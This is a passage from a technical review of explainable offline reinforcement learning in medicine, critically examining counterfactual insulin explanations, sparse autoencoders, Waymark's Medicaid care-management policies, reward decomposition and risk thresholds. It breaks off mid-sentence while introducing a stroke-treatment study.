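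The researchers tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. They used 18 one-hour segments for each test, generated ten alternatives per segment, and compared them with a rerun of the original policy. An alternative counted as an advantage if, relative to the rerun, its gain in reward was proportionally larger than its change in doses. For example, it could improve the reward twice as much as the rerun did while changing the doses only one and a half times as much.

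| Version | Advantage, one simulated patient | Advantage, three simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| All doses can change | 67% | 86% |
| Fixed dose of 0.03 units below 100 mg/dL | 52% | 65% |
| Original policy's dose below 100 mg/dL | 0% | 41% |

AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) reports better alternatives in "over 50–80%" of cases across the insulin tests and a second set of tests on Lunar Lander. But on Lunar Lander, rerunning the original policy without any new advice found a higher-scoring alternative in 61% of cases with one setting and 50% with several. Some of the apparent improvements may therefore come from chance or from how the researchers reran the policy. A stricter method would change only the doses and keep everything else about the hour the same, including random variation. Dong and colleagues mention earlier work that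 used a causal model to do this, but they chose not to depend on one.

The one-hour segments are another concern because, as Dong and colleagues note, insulin takes time to work and keeps working for a long time. A larger dose late in the hour could earn a better score by the end of that hour and still cause dangerously low glucose afterwards.

### Changing the patient instead

Saulières uses the term "counterfactual explanation" for changes to the policy's input, which here is the patient's data. An example might be "If glucose had been 150 instead of 190, the system would have given 0.02 units less." Dong and colleagues' counterfactuals change the doses instead, as in "If the system had given 0.01 units more at 10.15, glucose would have stayed in range." This second type evaluates the decision and suggests a better one, but doesn't explain why the system chose the original dose.

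The two kinds also need different evidence. Changing the patient's features requires only the policy and a realistic altered patient. Changing the doses requires knowing how the patient would have responded, which a good simulator can supply for blood glucose. DeepEN was developed from past records without a simulator, so an explanation such as "more protein on day 2 would have saved her" would be subject to all the confounding in those records. But an altered series of doses can expose a poor policy, and this method works just as well on decisions made by people.

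### Reading the network's internal activations

Shapley values and counterfactuals explain a network using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a patient record. A single activation usually has no clear meaning, because the network uses the same numbers for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these purposes. It converts the activations into a larger list of features, most of which are zero for any given record, and then uses that list to approximate the original activations. If this works, each feature may correspond to something a person can recognise.

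*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried this on an agent that plays a sorting game. The agent must put nine objects into four buckets according to a hidden rule. There are two possible rules, and each shape goes in a different bucket under each one. The agent can tell which rule applies only from whether the game accepts or rejects its moves. It usually guesses one rule first and switches after a rejection.

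The autoencoder minimised the sum of the error in rebuilding the activations, the total size of the features, and the error in predicting the agent's scores for possible moves. The last term encouraged it to keep information that affected the agent's choices. Some of the features were easy to interpret. One was active when the agent successfully put squares in bucket 2. Another was active at the start of a game when the agent put circles in bucket 1, a move that worked about half the time. That feature seems to represent a first guess about the rule.

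The researchers selected features that, when active, matched a particular bucket at least 80% of the time. Together, these features covered every move to that bucket, but when at least one was active, the agent was using the bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature added its own false alarms. The researchers worked from saved activations and did not feed the altered features back into the agent, so their results show which features accompany a move but not whether they cause it.

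The sorting game is a favourable case because its designers know both rules and can label every move, whereas nobody has a complete list of the concepts a feeding policy should contain. DeepEN, MeDT and Delphi include neural networks that researchers could examine with a sparse autoencoder, but their developers explained them with other methods. For DeepEN, a researcher could look for a feature that is active in patients with falling phosphate, switch it off, and check whether the network still recommends fewer calories.

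## Medicaid care management: nine ranked interventions and 200 reviewed cases

Permutation importance, Shapley values and sparse autoencoders explain a policy through calculations. Researchers can also ask people to read the charts of patients for whom the policy and the staff disagreed, and work out why. Basu and five coauthors tried this in 2025 with a system that ranks services for Medicaid patients. The system comes from Waymark, which provides clinical and social support to these patients. All six authors work there, so the company was evaluating its own system on its own records.

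The intended users include community health workers, who help patients with practical and social problems. Doctors and nurses usually have protocols to follow, but community health workers often have no standard guidance on which problem to tackle first. A ranked list could therefore be useful to them, but it is hard for reviewers to check without a guideline to compare it with.

### Nine interventions, one at a time

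The study used the records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington who took part in care management in 2023 and 2024. An earlier algorithm had identified them as likely to need emergency or hospital care. Their average age was 34.5. About half had visited an emergency department in the previous six months, and 23% had stayed in hospital. Among them, 38% had depression, 30% had diabetes, 20% had a substance use disorder and 15% had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Housing was unstable for 27%, and 23% lacked reliable access to food. Basu trained the system on 2,222 of these patients, used 635 to choose its settings and kept 318 for testing.

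The system ranks nine interventions: substance use support, mental health support, chronic condition support, watchful waiting, and help with food, housing, transport, utilities or childcare. It can select only one at each decision. If it could combine the eight active services freely, it would have to compare 256 options.

A neural network with two hidden layers takes in the patient's demographic details, illnesses, social needs, past use of care and past interventions, and outputs nine action values, one for each intervention. It learns by SARSA, so each recorded decision supplies a target only for the value of the intervention that staff chose. The outputs for interventions that staff seldom chose therefore get very little direct training.

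### Rewards and exclusions

The reward has five parts.

| Part | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Acute event penalty | The patient goes to the emergency department or is admitted to hospital |
| Risk reduction | The patient's calculated risk score falls, in proportion to the fall |
| Prevention bonus | No acute event follows; the amount depends on the patient's earlier risk |
| Matching bonus | The intervention fits the patient's main area of risk |
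| Safety penalty | The intervention breaks a safety constraint |

The matching bonus rewards an intervention that the designers consider suitable, even if the patient then gets worse. The article does not give the relative sizes of the five parts, so a reader can't tell how much of the ranking comes from predicted outcomes and how much from the designers' judgment.

The system also masks, or removes, interventions that break clinical rules or seem unsuitable for the patient. If food assistance has the highest value for someone but is masked, the system will recommend something else for a reason unrelated to predicted benefit. A faithful explanation of the list would have to name the masked interventions separately. Basu does not list the masking rules or report how often they changed the first choice.

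### A simulated reduction in acute events

Basu tested the policy in simulation, and no patient in the study received care according to it. The simulator was a second neural network, trained to predict how a patient's state would change after each intervention. It produced two histories for each test patient, one following the staff's decisions and one following the policy's. The rate of acute events was 46% under the policy and 58% under the staff's decisions, a difference of 12 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). Even if the simulator is accurate, preventing one event might require using the policy for anywhere from 5 to 45 patients.

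This kind of evidence is common in the field. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 offline reinforcement learning studies in health care, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical data, and only three tested their models in a prospective trial with people.

The simulator was reasonably good at predicting what happened after the staff's own decisions. Given one patient who had an event and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient 78% of the time. Its predicted rates differed from the observed rates by an average of 8 percentage points, which is a large error when the effect to be measured is 12 points. Some of this error would cancel if it affected both policies equally. But we can't use past records to check the simulator's accuracy for interventions that staff almost never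 chose, and the policy chose one of these very often.

Basu also reports an infinite "number needed to harm" and takes it to mean that following the policy made nobody worse off. But it shows only that the average result was better. If the policy prevented events for 20 patients in 100 and caused them for 8 others, the event rate would still fall by 12 percentage points. For the third of patients at lowest risk, the confidence interval for the benefit includes zero.

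The simulated differences between demographic groups were smaller under the policy. The gap between racial and ethnic groups fell from 8.9% to 5.6%, still above the 5% Basu had set as acceptable. Some groups in these comparisons included very few people. The whole dataset had 33 Asian patients, so a tenth of it would contain about three.

### Coding 200 disagreements

Basu used grounded theory, a social science method for building categories from individual cases, to find out why the policy and the staff differed. The researchers chose a purposive sample of 200 disagreements, selected to cover different situations. It included patients whose main risk was medical, behavioural or social, some of whom later had an acute event and some of whom did not. This kind of sample is good for finding many kinds of disagreement, but it can't show how common each kind is.

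Two coders with backgrounds in internal medicine and social science read the cases and coded them in three stages. In open coding, each coder separately labelled the factors that seemed to explain a disagreement, such as "asthma" or "mould in the flat". In axial coding, they compared the labels and grouped those that recurred together, perhaps under "housing and breathing". In selective coding, they refined the groups into final themes.

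| Theme | What the coders credited to the policy | What they thought staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and lung disease | Connected poor housing with breathing problems | Gave these needs lower priority |
| Food and chronic disease | Addressed both, one after the other | Often addressed only one |
| Substance use | Found it behind anxiety or depression | Offered mental health support alone |
| Housing and mental health | Put housing first or alternated the two | Focused on mental health |
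| Transport and access to care | Offered transport around outpatient visits | Usually waited until after a hospital stay |
| Utilities and medical equipment | Noticed patients whose devices needed power or water | Often missed the connection |
| Isolation and missed treatment | Addressed underlying social needs | Leaned towards watchful waiting |

All seven Waymark themes favour the policy, and none covers good decisions by staff or cases where either choice was reasonable. Staff were probably right in at least some of the 200 disagreements, since they know things that may not be in the record, such as that a patient has already refused help. In the blinded review of Delphi, physicians approved of most of the original doctors' decisions.

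Basu does not report blinding the coders to which recommendation was the policy's. Blinding would have been hard because their task was to explain why the policy differed from staff. The article describes the coding in the first person, which suggests that the coders were authors and therefore Waymark employees. They discussed their possible biases in regular meetings and recorded their decisions. These precautions are sensible, but a coder who expects the policy to be insightful can still find an insight in a long chart.

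A blinded review could have shown the coders two recommendations for each patient in random order and asked which was better, with "neither" as an option. The coders could then have learned the source of each recommendation and tried to explain the difference. This order would have kept their judgment of quality separate from their search for a reason.

### What a kappa of 0.82 measures

The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement *pₑ* that two coders would reach by chance:

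κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose each coder applies the label "food insecurity" to half of the 200 cases. They would agree on 50% of cases by chance. If they agree on 182 cases, or 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.82. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

A high kappa means that the coders applied labels consistently, but they could still both be wrong. Two coders who read about mould and asthma in a chart might both write "housing and lung disease", even if the network had ranked the interventions by the number of recent emergency visits. Their kappa would be 1 even though the explanation was false. The coders also had the same employer and the same charts, and may have had the same expectation about the policy, all of which could lead them to make the same mistake.

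Basu reports kappa for open coding, the first stage, so the figure measures the coders' agreement on the factors in individual cases. They developed the seven themes afterward by comparison and refinement, and kappa does not measure whether another team would have arrived at the same themes.

### Comparing the themes with the recommendations

The policy's recommendations provide a simple check on the themes. If the policy often connected housing with lung disease, or food with diabetes, it should recommend help with housing and food fairly often.

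| Intervention | Share of staff decisions | Share of policy recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition support | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | Under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

The policy recommended help with housing less than a third as often as staff did, and help with food a ninth as often. The theme of housing and mental health also fits poorly, because the policy recommended help with both much less often than staff did.

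The themes could still be accurate for a small number of patients. Staff may have offered housing assistance widely, while the policy reserved it for people whose homes were making them ill, in which case a low total would be a sign of precision. Basu could have tested this by comparing how often housing came first for patients with both unstable housing and lung disease and for patients with unstable housing alone, but the article gives only the totals.

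Another difficulty is that, according to the first theme, the policy recommended housing and chronic condition interventions "concurrently", but it can select only one intervention at a time. The coders may have meant the top two items on the list, or recommendations made on successive occasions. If they meant successive recommendations, such pairs must have been rare. The policy recommended chronic condition support 54 times as often as food assistance, so at most about one in 54 chronic condition recommendations could have been paired with its own food recommendation.

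Basu also reports that two themes about medical and social needs accounted for 65% of the simulated reduction in acute events. Basu calls them theme 3, "integrated medical-social needs assessment", and theme 5, "housing-health interactions". But in the article's list of seven themes, theme 3 is substance use and theme 5 is transport, so it isn't clear which cases the 65% covers.

Even without this mismatch, the figure would be hard to reconcile with the recommendations. The article reports one event prevented for every 4.2 patients with needs involving housing and breathing or food and diabetes, a reduction of about 24 percentage points. To account for 65% of the overall 12-point reduction, or 7.8 points, these patients would have to make up about a third of everyone in the test. But housing and food assistance together were only 4% of the policy's recommendations, so unless the policy spread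 them very thinly across these patients, much of the benefit must have come from other services. For a patient with diabetes and too little food, that service would often have been chronic condition support, which staff also chose most often.

### Testing for a link between housing and lung disease

A policy may recommend housing assistance to the right patients without connecting housing with lung disease, since it could respond to each separately. To check, a researcher can create four versions of one patient's record and compare the value of housing assistance with the value of chronic condition support in each. The values below are invented.

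| Patient | Value of housing assistance minus value of chronic condition support |
|---|---|
| Stable housing, no lung disease | −0.30 |
| Unstable housing, no lung disease | −0.10 |
| Stable housing, lung disease | −0.40 |
| Unstable housing, lung disease | +0.05 |

Unstable housing raises the difference by 0.20 for a patient without lung disease and by 0.45 for a patient with it. The additional 0.25 is the interaction, and it moves housing assistance into first place. If unstable housing added 0.20 in both cases, the network would still use both housing and lung disease, but there would be no interaction between them.

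Repeating this test across many patients would show whether the link was general or appeared in a few charts. Basu reports no such test.

A list of the network's inputs could rule out some explanations even sooner. The coders' first theme concerns poor housing conditions, but the article's summary of patients' social needs records only whether housing was unstable. If the network has no other input about the home, it cannot have responded to mould, even though a coder could have read about mould in the notes. Similarly, the theme about utilities can explain the network's recommendations only if its inputs show which patients depend on an oxygen machine or need to refrigerate medicine.

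### Why the policy chose substance use support

Substance use support rose from almost nothing to 26% of recommendations, while mental health support fell from 34% to 4%. Basu argues that the policy often identified substance use as the cause of anxiety and depression symptoms, which staff treated without addressing that cause. According to the article, the change reflects patterns the algorithm learned, not a "devaluation" of mental health services. But the system ranks interventions by value, so apart from the effect of the mask, an intervention can rank below the alternatives only if the network assigns it a lower value.

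The clinical argument is plausible. A fifth of the patients had a substance use disorder, and staff recorded support for it in fewer than one decision in a thousand. However, that figure is so low that it may reflect how Waymark recorded its work more than what staff did. A care worker who discussed a patient's drinking during a visit about depression might have entered the whole visit as mental health support. Together, the two categories made up 34% of staff decisions and 30% of the policy's recommendations. If staff used one label for both kinds of help, much of the apparent insight would be a difference in labelling. Someone could check this by reading a random sample of visits recorded as mental health support and counting those that dealt with alcohol or drugs.

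The matching bonus could also have produced the change. Suppose an acute event subtracts 1 point from the reward, the matching bonus adds 0.2, and the designers count substance use as a patient's main risk. With substance use support, she has a 50% chance of an event, so the expected reward for this step is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. With mental health support, her chance of an event is 40% and there is no bonus, so the expected reward is −0.4. The system would rank substance use support first even though it leads to more events. If the designers used only the three broad areas of medical, behavioural and social risk, both services might earn the bonus, which would then not explain why the system preferred one of them. The bonus could still help explain why chronic condition support displaced food and housing in patients whose main risk was medical.

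The bonus also weakens the chart review as evidence. The coders looked for a fit between the recommendation and the patient's needs, and the designers had rewarded the system for producing that fit. A reviewer who finds substance use in the chart may conclude that the policy learned its importance, when the designers had built in the connection. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, warns that a badly specified reward can leave a system unable to make meaningful treatment suggestions. Splitting each action value into the part due to acute events and the part due to the bonus would show which part put substance use support first.

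Another possibility is that the network had too few examples of substance use support to learn a reliable value for it. The article does not give the total number of decisions, but if each of the 2,222 training patients had ten, staff would have chosen substance use support no more than about 22 times. When penalties outweigh bonuses, training pushes the values of common interventions below zero. An intervention with hardly any examples may keep a value near its starting point, close to zero, and so rank first. The mask would then limit the recommendation to patients for whom it seemed suitable, and a coder reading their charts would find good reasons for it. Waymark's later work shows that this kind of error can occur in its data. In the supplement to *Measuring and reducing intervention misalignment in next best action selection*, a study of a later policy called PEARL, Basu, Sheth and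 Patel attribute one comparison method's very poor result to extrapolation to actions that staff had not taken.

The size of the change also undermines the argument that SARSA would keep recommendations close to normal practice. If both columns of the table describe the same decisions, the policy's choice differed from the staff's in at least 44% of them, because the policy's combined share for chronic condition support and substance use support is 44 percentage points higher than the staff's.

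### Why the doubly robust estimate cannot rule out confounding

Confounding could explain the other changes if staff gave chronic condition support mainly to people who answer the phone and keep appointments. The policy would then learn that chronic condition support works well, even if the patients' own engagement caused the better outcomes.

Basu tried to address this with a doubly robust estimate, which came close to the simulated result. For a single decision, the method estimates the event rate under the policy by averaging the following quantity over all patients:

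m(x, a*) + [1 if staff chose a*, otherwise 0] / e(x) × (y − m(x, a*))

Here *a\** is the recommended intervention and m(x, a\*) is the predicted chance of an event for a patient with record *x*. The outcome *y* is 1 if an event occurred and 0 if not, and e(x) is the probability that staff would choose *a\** for such a patient. The second half of the formula corrects the prediction using patients who received the recommended intervention. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is accurate in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. But both must account for everything that influenced the staff's choice and the outcome.

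In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with identical records, half received chronic condition support and half received mental health support. The two services are equally effective. Of the patients who engage with their care, 30% have an acute event, compared with 60% of the rest. Staff gave chronic condition support to 80 engaged patients and 20 others, and mental health support to 20 engaged patients and 80 others, but nobody recorded which patients were engaged.

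| | Chronic condition support | Mental health support |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged patients | 80 | 20 |
| Other patients | 20 | 80 |
| Patients with an acute event | 36% | 54% |

The overall event rate is 45%. If a policy recommends chronic condition support for everyone, a simple outcome model predicts a rate of 36%, an improvement of 9 points. The doubly robust method corrects this prediction using the 100 patients who received that service. Their actual rate was also 36%, so the correction is zero and both methods estimate the same 9-point benefit. If the model had wrongly predicted 40%, the correction would have brought the estimate back to 36%. But the true rate under the policy would remain 45%, with no benefit, because giving everyone the same service would not make more patients engage.

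The agreement means even less for substance use support, because the correction uses only patients who received the recommended intervention, and almost nobody received this one. If the probability of receiving it was one in a thousand, each matching decision would have a weight of 1,000. If the test data contained no matching decisions, there would be no correction, and that part of the estimate would equal the outcome model's prediction.

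Basu took the agreement as reassuring, but according to the article's limitations section, the analysis may not fully account for unmeasured factors that change over time, and a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. In the later supplement, Basu and colleagues mention plans for a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using a new system at different times, in random order.

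## Splitting a ranking score into parts

The matching bonus may explain why Waymark's care-management system ranked substance use support above mental health support, but a single action value can't show whether it did, because the network learned only from the total reward. With reward decomposition, the system learns a separate action value for each kind of reward and ranks the interventions by the sum of those values.

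Earlier researchers had split rewards to speed up learning. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the same idea to explain decisions. If the reward has several parts, labelled *c*, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

and the reasons for ranking intervention A above intervention B are the differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, A) − Q_c(s, B)

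A positive difference counts in favour of A. Shapley values would instead divide the same gap among the patient's features. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the reward | Substance use support | Mental health support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute events | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Risk reduction | +0.05 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Matching bonus | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| **Total** | **−0.15** | **−0.20** | **+0.05** |

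Substance use support scores 0.05 higher overall, but the bonus is the only part of the score that is higher for it. The system predicts that mental health support would lead to fewer acute events and a slightly larger fall in risk.

The designers can also use the table to test their own choices. If they cut the bonus to a third of its size, the advantage from the bonus would shrink from 0.08 to about 0.027, and mental health support would move into first place. With SARSA, they could calculate this without retraining the network, because SARSA assumes that staff make all the later decisions, and the size of the bonus doesn't affect what staff did. With Q-learning, a smaller bonus could also change the later decisions, and therefore the other two parts of the score.

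### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

Three differences are easy to read, but some rewards have many more parts. The reward for a system that plays the computer game Dota 2 has over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the reasons needed to establish the order.

The calculation starts with *d*, the total size of all the differences that count against A. The positive half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds *d*. In the example, *d* is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and the bonus alone exceeds it.

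The negative half shows why A needs every advantage in that set. Let *v* be the sum of the chosen advantages, excluding the smallest. The negative half is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds *v*. Here the bonus is the only advantage, so *v* is zero and the largest disadvantage is enough. The explanation becomes "Substance use support ranks first because of the matching bonus, despite a worse forecast for acute events." It leaves out the small difference in risk reduction.

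A longer example shows what the negative half adds. Suppose A has advantages of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01 and disadvantages of 0.07 and 0.02. The disadvantages total 0.09, so A needs its two largest advantages, which sum to 0.11, to outweigh them. Without the 0.05, the disadvantage of 0.07 alone would outweigh the remaining 0.06. The explanation therefore lists these three reasons instead of all five.

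The result depends on how the designers divide and label the reward. If they merged the bonus with risk reduction and called the combined part "meeting the patient's needs", that part's advantage would be 0.07. The explanation would still match the calculation, but a care manager would no longer see that a bonus had decided the order.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar problem in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft simulation. Besides the rewards for landing safely and not crashing, the standard version gives smaller *shaping* rewards to guide learning, such as one for slowing down. Close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of shaping rewards for speed and distance. They saw the same pattern at most other decision points. The spacecraft still landed safely because slowing down near the pad usually helps, but there is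 no similar assurance that pursuing a matching bonus will help.

According to Saulières, ten of the works that explain an action by its expected outcome use rewards, mostly by decomposing them, and several later projects have combined this method with other explanations.

### When the parts add up

The parts sum to the full action value only if the total reward is the sum of the parts' rewards and every part is calculated with the same discount factor and the same later decisions. Training each part separately can easily break the last condition.

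Suppose the patient's next state has two options. Housing assistance has a value of −0.10 for acute events and no bonus, for a total of −0.10. Chronic condition support has −0.30 for acute events and +0.25 for the bonus, for a total of −0.05. Hybrid reward architecture updates each part as if the next action will be the best one for that part. It adds the −0.10 from housing assistance to the +0.25 from chronic condition support and gets +0.15, a total that neither option has.

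Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by choosing the next action once, for all parts together:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in the next state. In the example, that action is chronic condition support, so the parts use −0.30 and +0.25, which sum to the correct total of −0.05. In a decomposed version of SARSA, a⁺ is the action staff actually took next.

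The researchers compared the three methods in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values. Their method and decomposed SARSA came close to the correct values for every part, but the hybrid architecture did not. The hybrid agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values explained this behavior, since they predicted reward both from collecting gold elsewhere and from coming back for the treasure afterward.

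The method also provably converges to the correct value for every part, but only when the values are stored in a table and the agent tries every action in every state without limit. Care records fall far short of that coverage. Staff at Waymark almost never recorded substance use support, so the forecast of acute events for that action could be badly wrong even if the parts add up exactly to the score.

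Some errors are easy to spot once the score is split into parts. In Lunar Lander, the hybrid architecture gave large positive values to penalties, which can only be zero or negative. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network's weights. The same check works in a care system, because the part for acute events should never rise above zero.

Developers have to build the decomposition into the system that makes the ranking. A decomposed network trained afterwards to explain an existing system is a surrogate model, and its parts may sum to a different score from the one that system used.

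### Splitting by treatment

When a recommendation combines several treatments, a doctor may want to know how much each one contributes. For fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, the simplest split is

Q(s, fluids, vasopressor) = Q₁(s, fluids) + Q₂(s, vasopressor)

With two treatments at five levels each, the system would learn ten values for a patient state instead of 25. But the split is exact only if the problem separates into independent problems, one for each treatment, each with its own states and rewards.

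Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, relaxed this requirement. They assume that each treatment directly changes a separate set of patient variables, but allow those variables to interact afterwards and affect a shared reward. Their method learns a value for each treatment on its own, then trains another network to combine the values. They also assume that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome.

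The study divided the doses in the Boston sepsis records into grids of 5 × 5 to 14 × 14 combinations. Across these grids, its method achieved a better trade-off between estimated value and effective sample size than a standard offline method and an earlier version that simply added the parts. The aim was to learn from fewer examples, and the study did not test whether the split helps anyone understand a recommendation.

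Adding separate values for fluids and vasopressors may not give a correct score, because both raise blood pressure and so do not act on separate variables. Suppose a patient's value is 40 with neither treatment, 60 with fluids alone, 58 with a vasopressor alone and 55 with both. A model that learned each contribution from patients who received a single treatment would add 20 and 18 to 40 and predict 78 for both. It would rank the combination first and attribute 20 points to fluids and 18 to the vasopressor, although the combination is worse than either treatment alone. A network that combines the values more flexibly could represent the true pattern, but the separate values would then no longer add up to the score.

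The same difficulty arises in care management. A system that values each service separately and adds up the values could compare all 256 combinations of Waymark's eight active services by learning only eight contributions. But it could not represent a patient for whom a food pantry is useful only with a ride there.

### Waymark's risk thresholds

In September 2025, a team at Waymark published three papers about systems that combine a ranking with explicit safety rules. All three used about 2.77 million recorded decisions for some 168,000 patients. The nine possible actions differed from the nine services in the earlier study. Most were ways of reaching and helping patients, such as a text message, a phone call, a home visit or a referral to a specialised service.

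The system in Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, goes by the name HACO. It first estimates each patient's risk of a near-term emergency visit or hospital admission, then sets a threshold τ from a separate set of records so that

Pr(predicted risk ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.10, the threshold was about 3.8%. HACO treats steps at or above it as unsafe and learns its policy from the rest. The α of 0.10 is the share of steps above the threshold, not a 10% chance of harm.

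The risk model uses only the patient's situation, mainly the time step and the previous reward, so it gives the same risk whether staff send a text or make a home visit. The threshold therefore removes all nine actions or none, although Basu and colleagues say that it removes unsafe actions. An explanation such as "we ruled out a phone call because it was too risky" would be false.

The filter kept 87.9% of steps, and the rate of harm among them was 1.15%, compared with 1.82% overall. Basu and colleagues present this as a 36.8% reduction. But 10,000 steps would include about 182 harmful events, with 101 in the 8,790 steps the filter kept and 81 in the 1,210 it set aside. The filter sorts patients by risk reasonably well, but sorting them doesn't prevent any of these events.

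The second system, FG-FARL, comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*. It sets a separate threshold τ_g for each group *g*, such as an age band or racial group, and can do this in two ways:

Equal coverage: τ_g = the (1 − α) quantile of predicted risk within group *g*

Capped harm: τ_g = the highest threshold at which the group's harm rate stays at or below h̄ + ε

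Here h̄ is the harm rate below HACO's single threshold, and ε is a tolerance. Under equal coverage, the system can treat two patients with the same predicted risk of 4% differently if their groups' thresholds are 3.5% and 4.5%. A faithful explanation would have to mention the patient's group.

The cap on harm was too loose to filter out many steps. With h̄ at about 1.1% and ε at 2 percentage points, it allowed a harm rate of about 3.1%, well above the 1.8% among all patients with no filter, so the system kept more than 99% of steps in every racial group.

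In one typical run, the estimated value was −0.165941 for FG-FARL and for HACO, and −0.165938 for a model that imitated staff. Basu and colleagues say the values are so close because harm is rare, the evaluation used few features, and the policies mostly agreed with staff. They also tested a neural network trained with conservative Q-learning, whose estimated value ranged from −4.3 to +4.2 between runs. Since the reward was never positive, the positive estimates must be wrong. Basu and colleagues call the network's results unstable and do not rely on them.

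A smaller α loosens the filter in the formula all three papers use, although they describe it as the stricter setting. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the threshold, so a manager who did this to be careful would let 95% of steps pass instead of 90%.

### A score with visible penalties

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a third system, whose score is already a sum of separate terms:

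score(s, a) = Q_mean − β Q_std − λ p_harm(s, a) − λ_cost c(a)

Several models, each trained on a different random sample of patients' histories, estimate the action value. Q_mean is the average of their estimates, and Q_std is the spread. The term p_harm is the predicted chance of harm, which in this system does depend on the action. The cost c(a) combines staff time, wages and travel. Managers can adjust the three weights, β, λ and λ_cost, without retraining any model.

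Before ranking the actions, the system removes any whose predicted risk is high compared with the risk of the same action for similar past patients. It typically uses the 200 most similar records. A high-risk action can therefore remain in the ranking if those patients were also at high risk.

The explanation method of Juozapaitis and colleagues also works on this score. In the invented example below, β is 0.5, λ is 1 and λ_cost is 0.5.

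| Term, after weighting | Phone call | Home visit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted value | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Uncertainty | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Risk of harm | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Staff time | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| **Score** | **−0.20** | **−0.24** | **+0.04** |

The phone call ranks first because it saves staff time, although the home visit has the better forecast. That may be sensible for a programme with few staff, but a patient's care manager should know that staff time decided the ranking. The score in the table also counts some of the risk of harm twice. The reward is negative when harm occurs, so the predicted value already includes the risk that the third term subtracts.

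Basu and colleagues varied the weight on staff time and estimated the results with fitted Q evaluation, which learns a fixed policy's action values from past records.

| Weight on staff time | Expected cost | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | −0.131 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | −0.147 |
| 1 | 1.01 | −0.153 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.153 |

Even a small weight makes the system almost always choose the cheapest actions, with a modest loss in estimated value. But the article's main text gives very different figures for a weight of zero: a cost of 0.05 and a value of about −0.00007. Basu and colleagues take a value of zero to mean that all the harms in the reward are eliminated. Choosing well between texts, calls and visits is very unlikely to prevent every emergency visit and admission, so an error in the evaluation model is a better explanation for the near-zero value.

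### When the models disagree about the order

The uncertainty penalty applies to each action separately, but a ranking depends on the gap between two actions' scores. Suppose five models estimate the values of substance use support (A) and mental health support (B). The table gives two possible sets of estimates for B.

| Model | A | B, first set | Gap | B, second set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
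| 1 | −0.09 | −0.23 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.22 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.17 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **−0.15** | **−0.20** | **0.05** | **−0.20** | **0.05** |

Both sets contain the same five numbers for B in a different order, so the averages and spreads are identical and Waymark's formula would give the same scores. In the second set, all five models rank A first, while in the first set one model reverses the order and another scores the two almost equally. To detect this difference, the system would have to calculate the gap between A and B within each model, then measure the spread of those gaps. Basu and colleagues do not report how often their models disagreed about the order.

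Models can agree more on a ranking than on the reasons for it. Suppose the matching bonus contributes 0.08 to the gap in every model. Subtracting it from the first set of gaps leaves 0.06, 0.01, −0.03, −0.07 and −0.12 for acute events and risk reduction together. Four of the five models rank substance use support first, but only two of them predict better outcomes from it. A care manager told only that four of the five models agree would overestimate the evidence for better outcomes.

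If four of the five models rank A higher, that does not mean A has an 80% chance of being better. The models learned from overlapping samples of the same records, so confounding in those records would bias all five.

### A gain that disappeared when the reward changed

A reward can also mislead when it is only a sensible medical outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied the choice of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients in a South Korean registry. It compared six treatment strategies over two decisions, one during the acute phase and one at discharge.

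The standard reward depended mainly on the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Leaving out an early reward that was missing for most patients, it was

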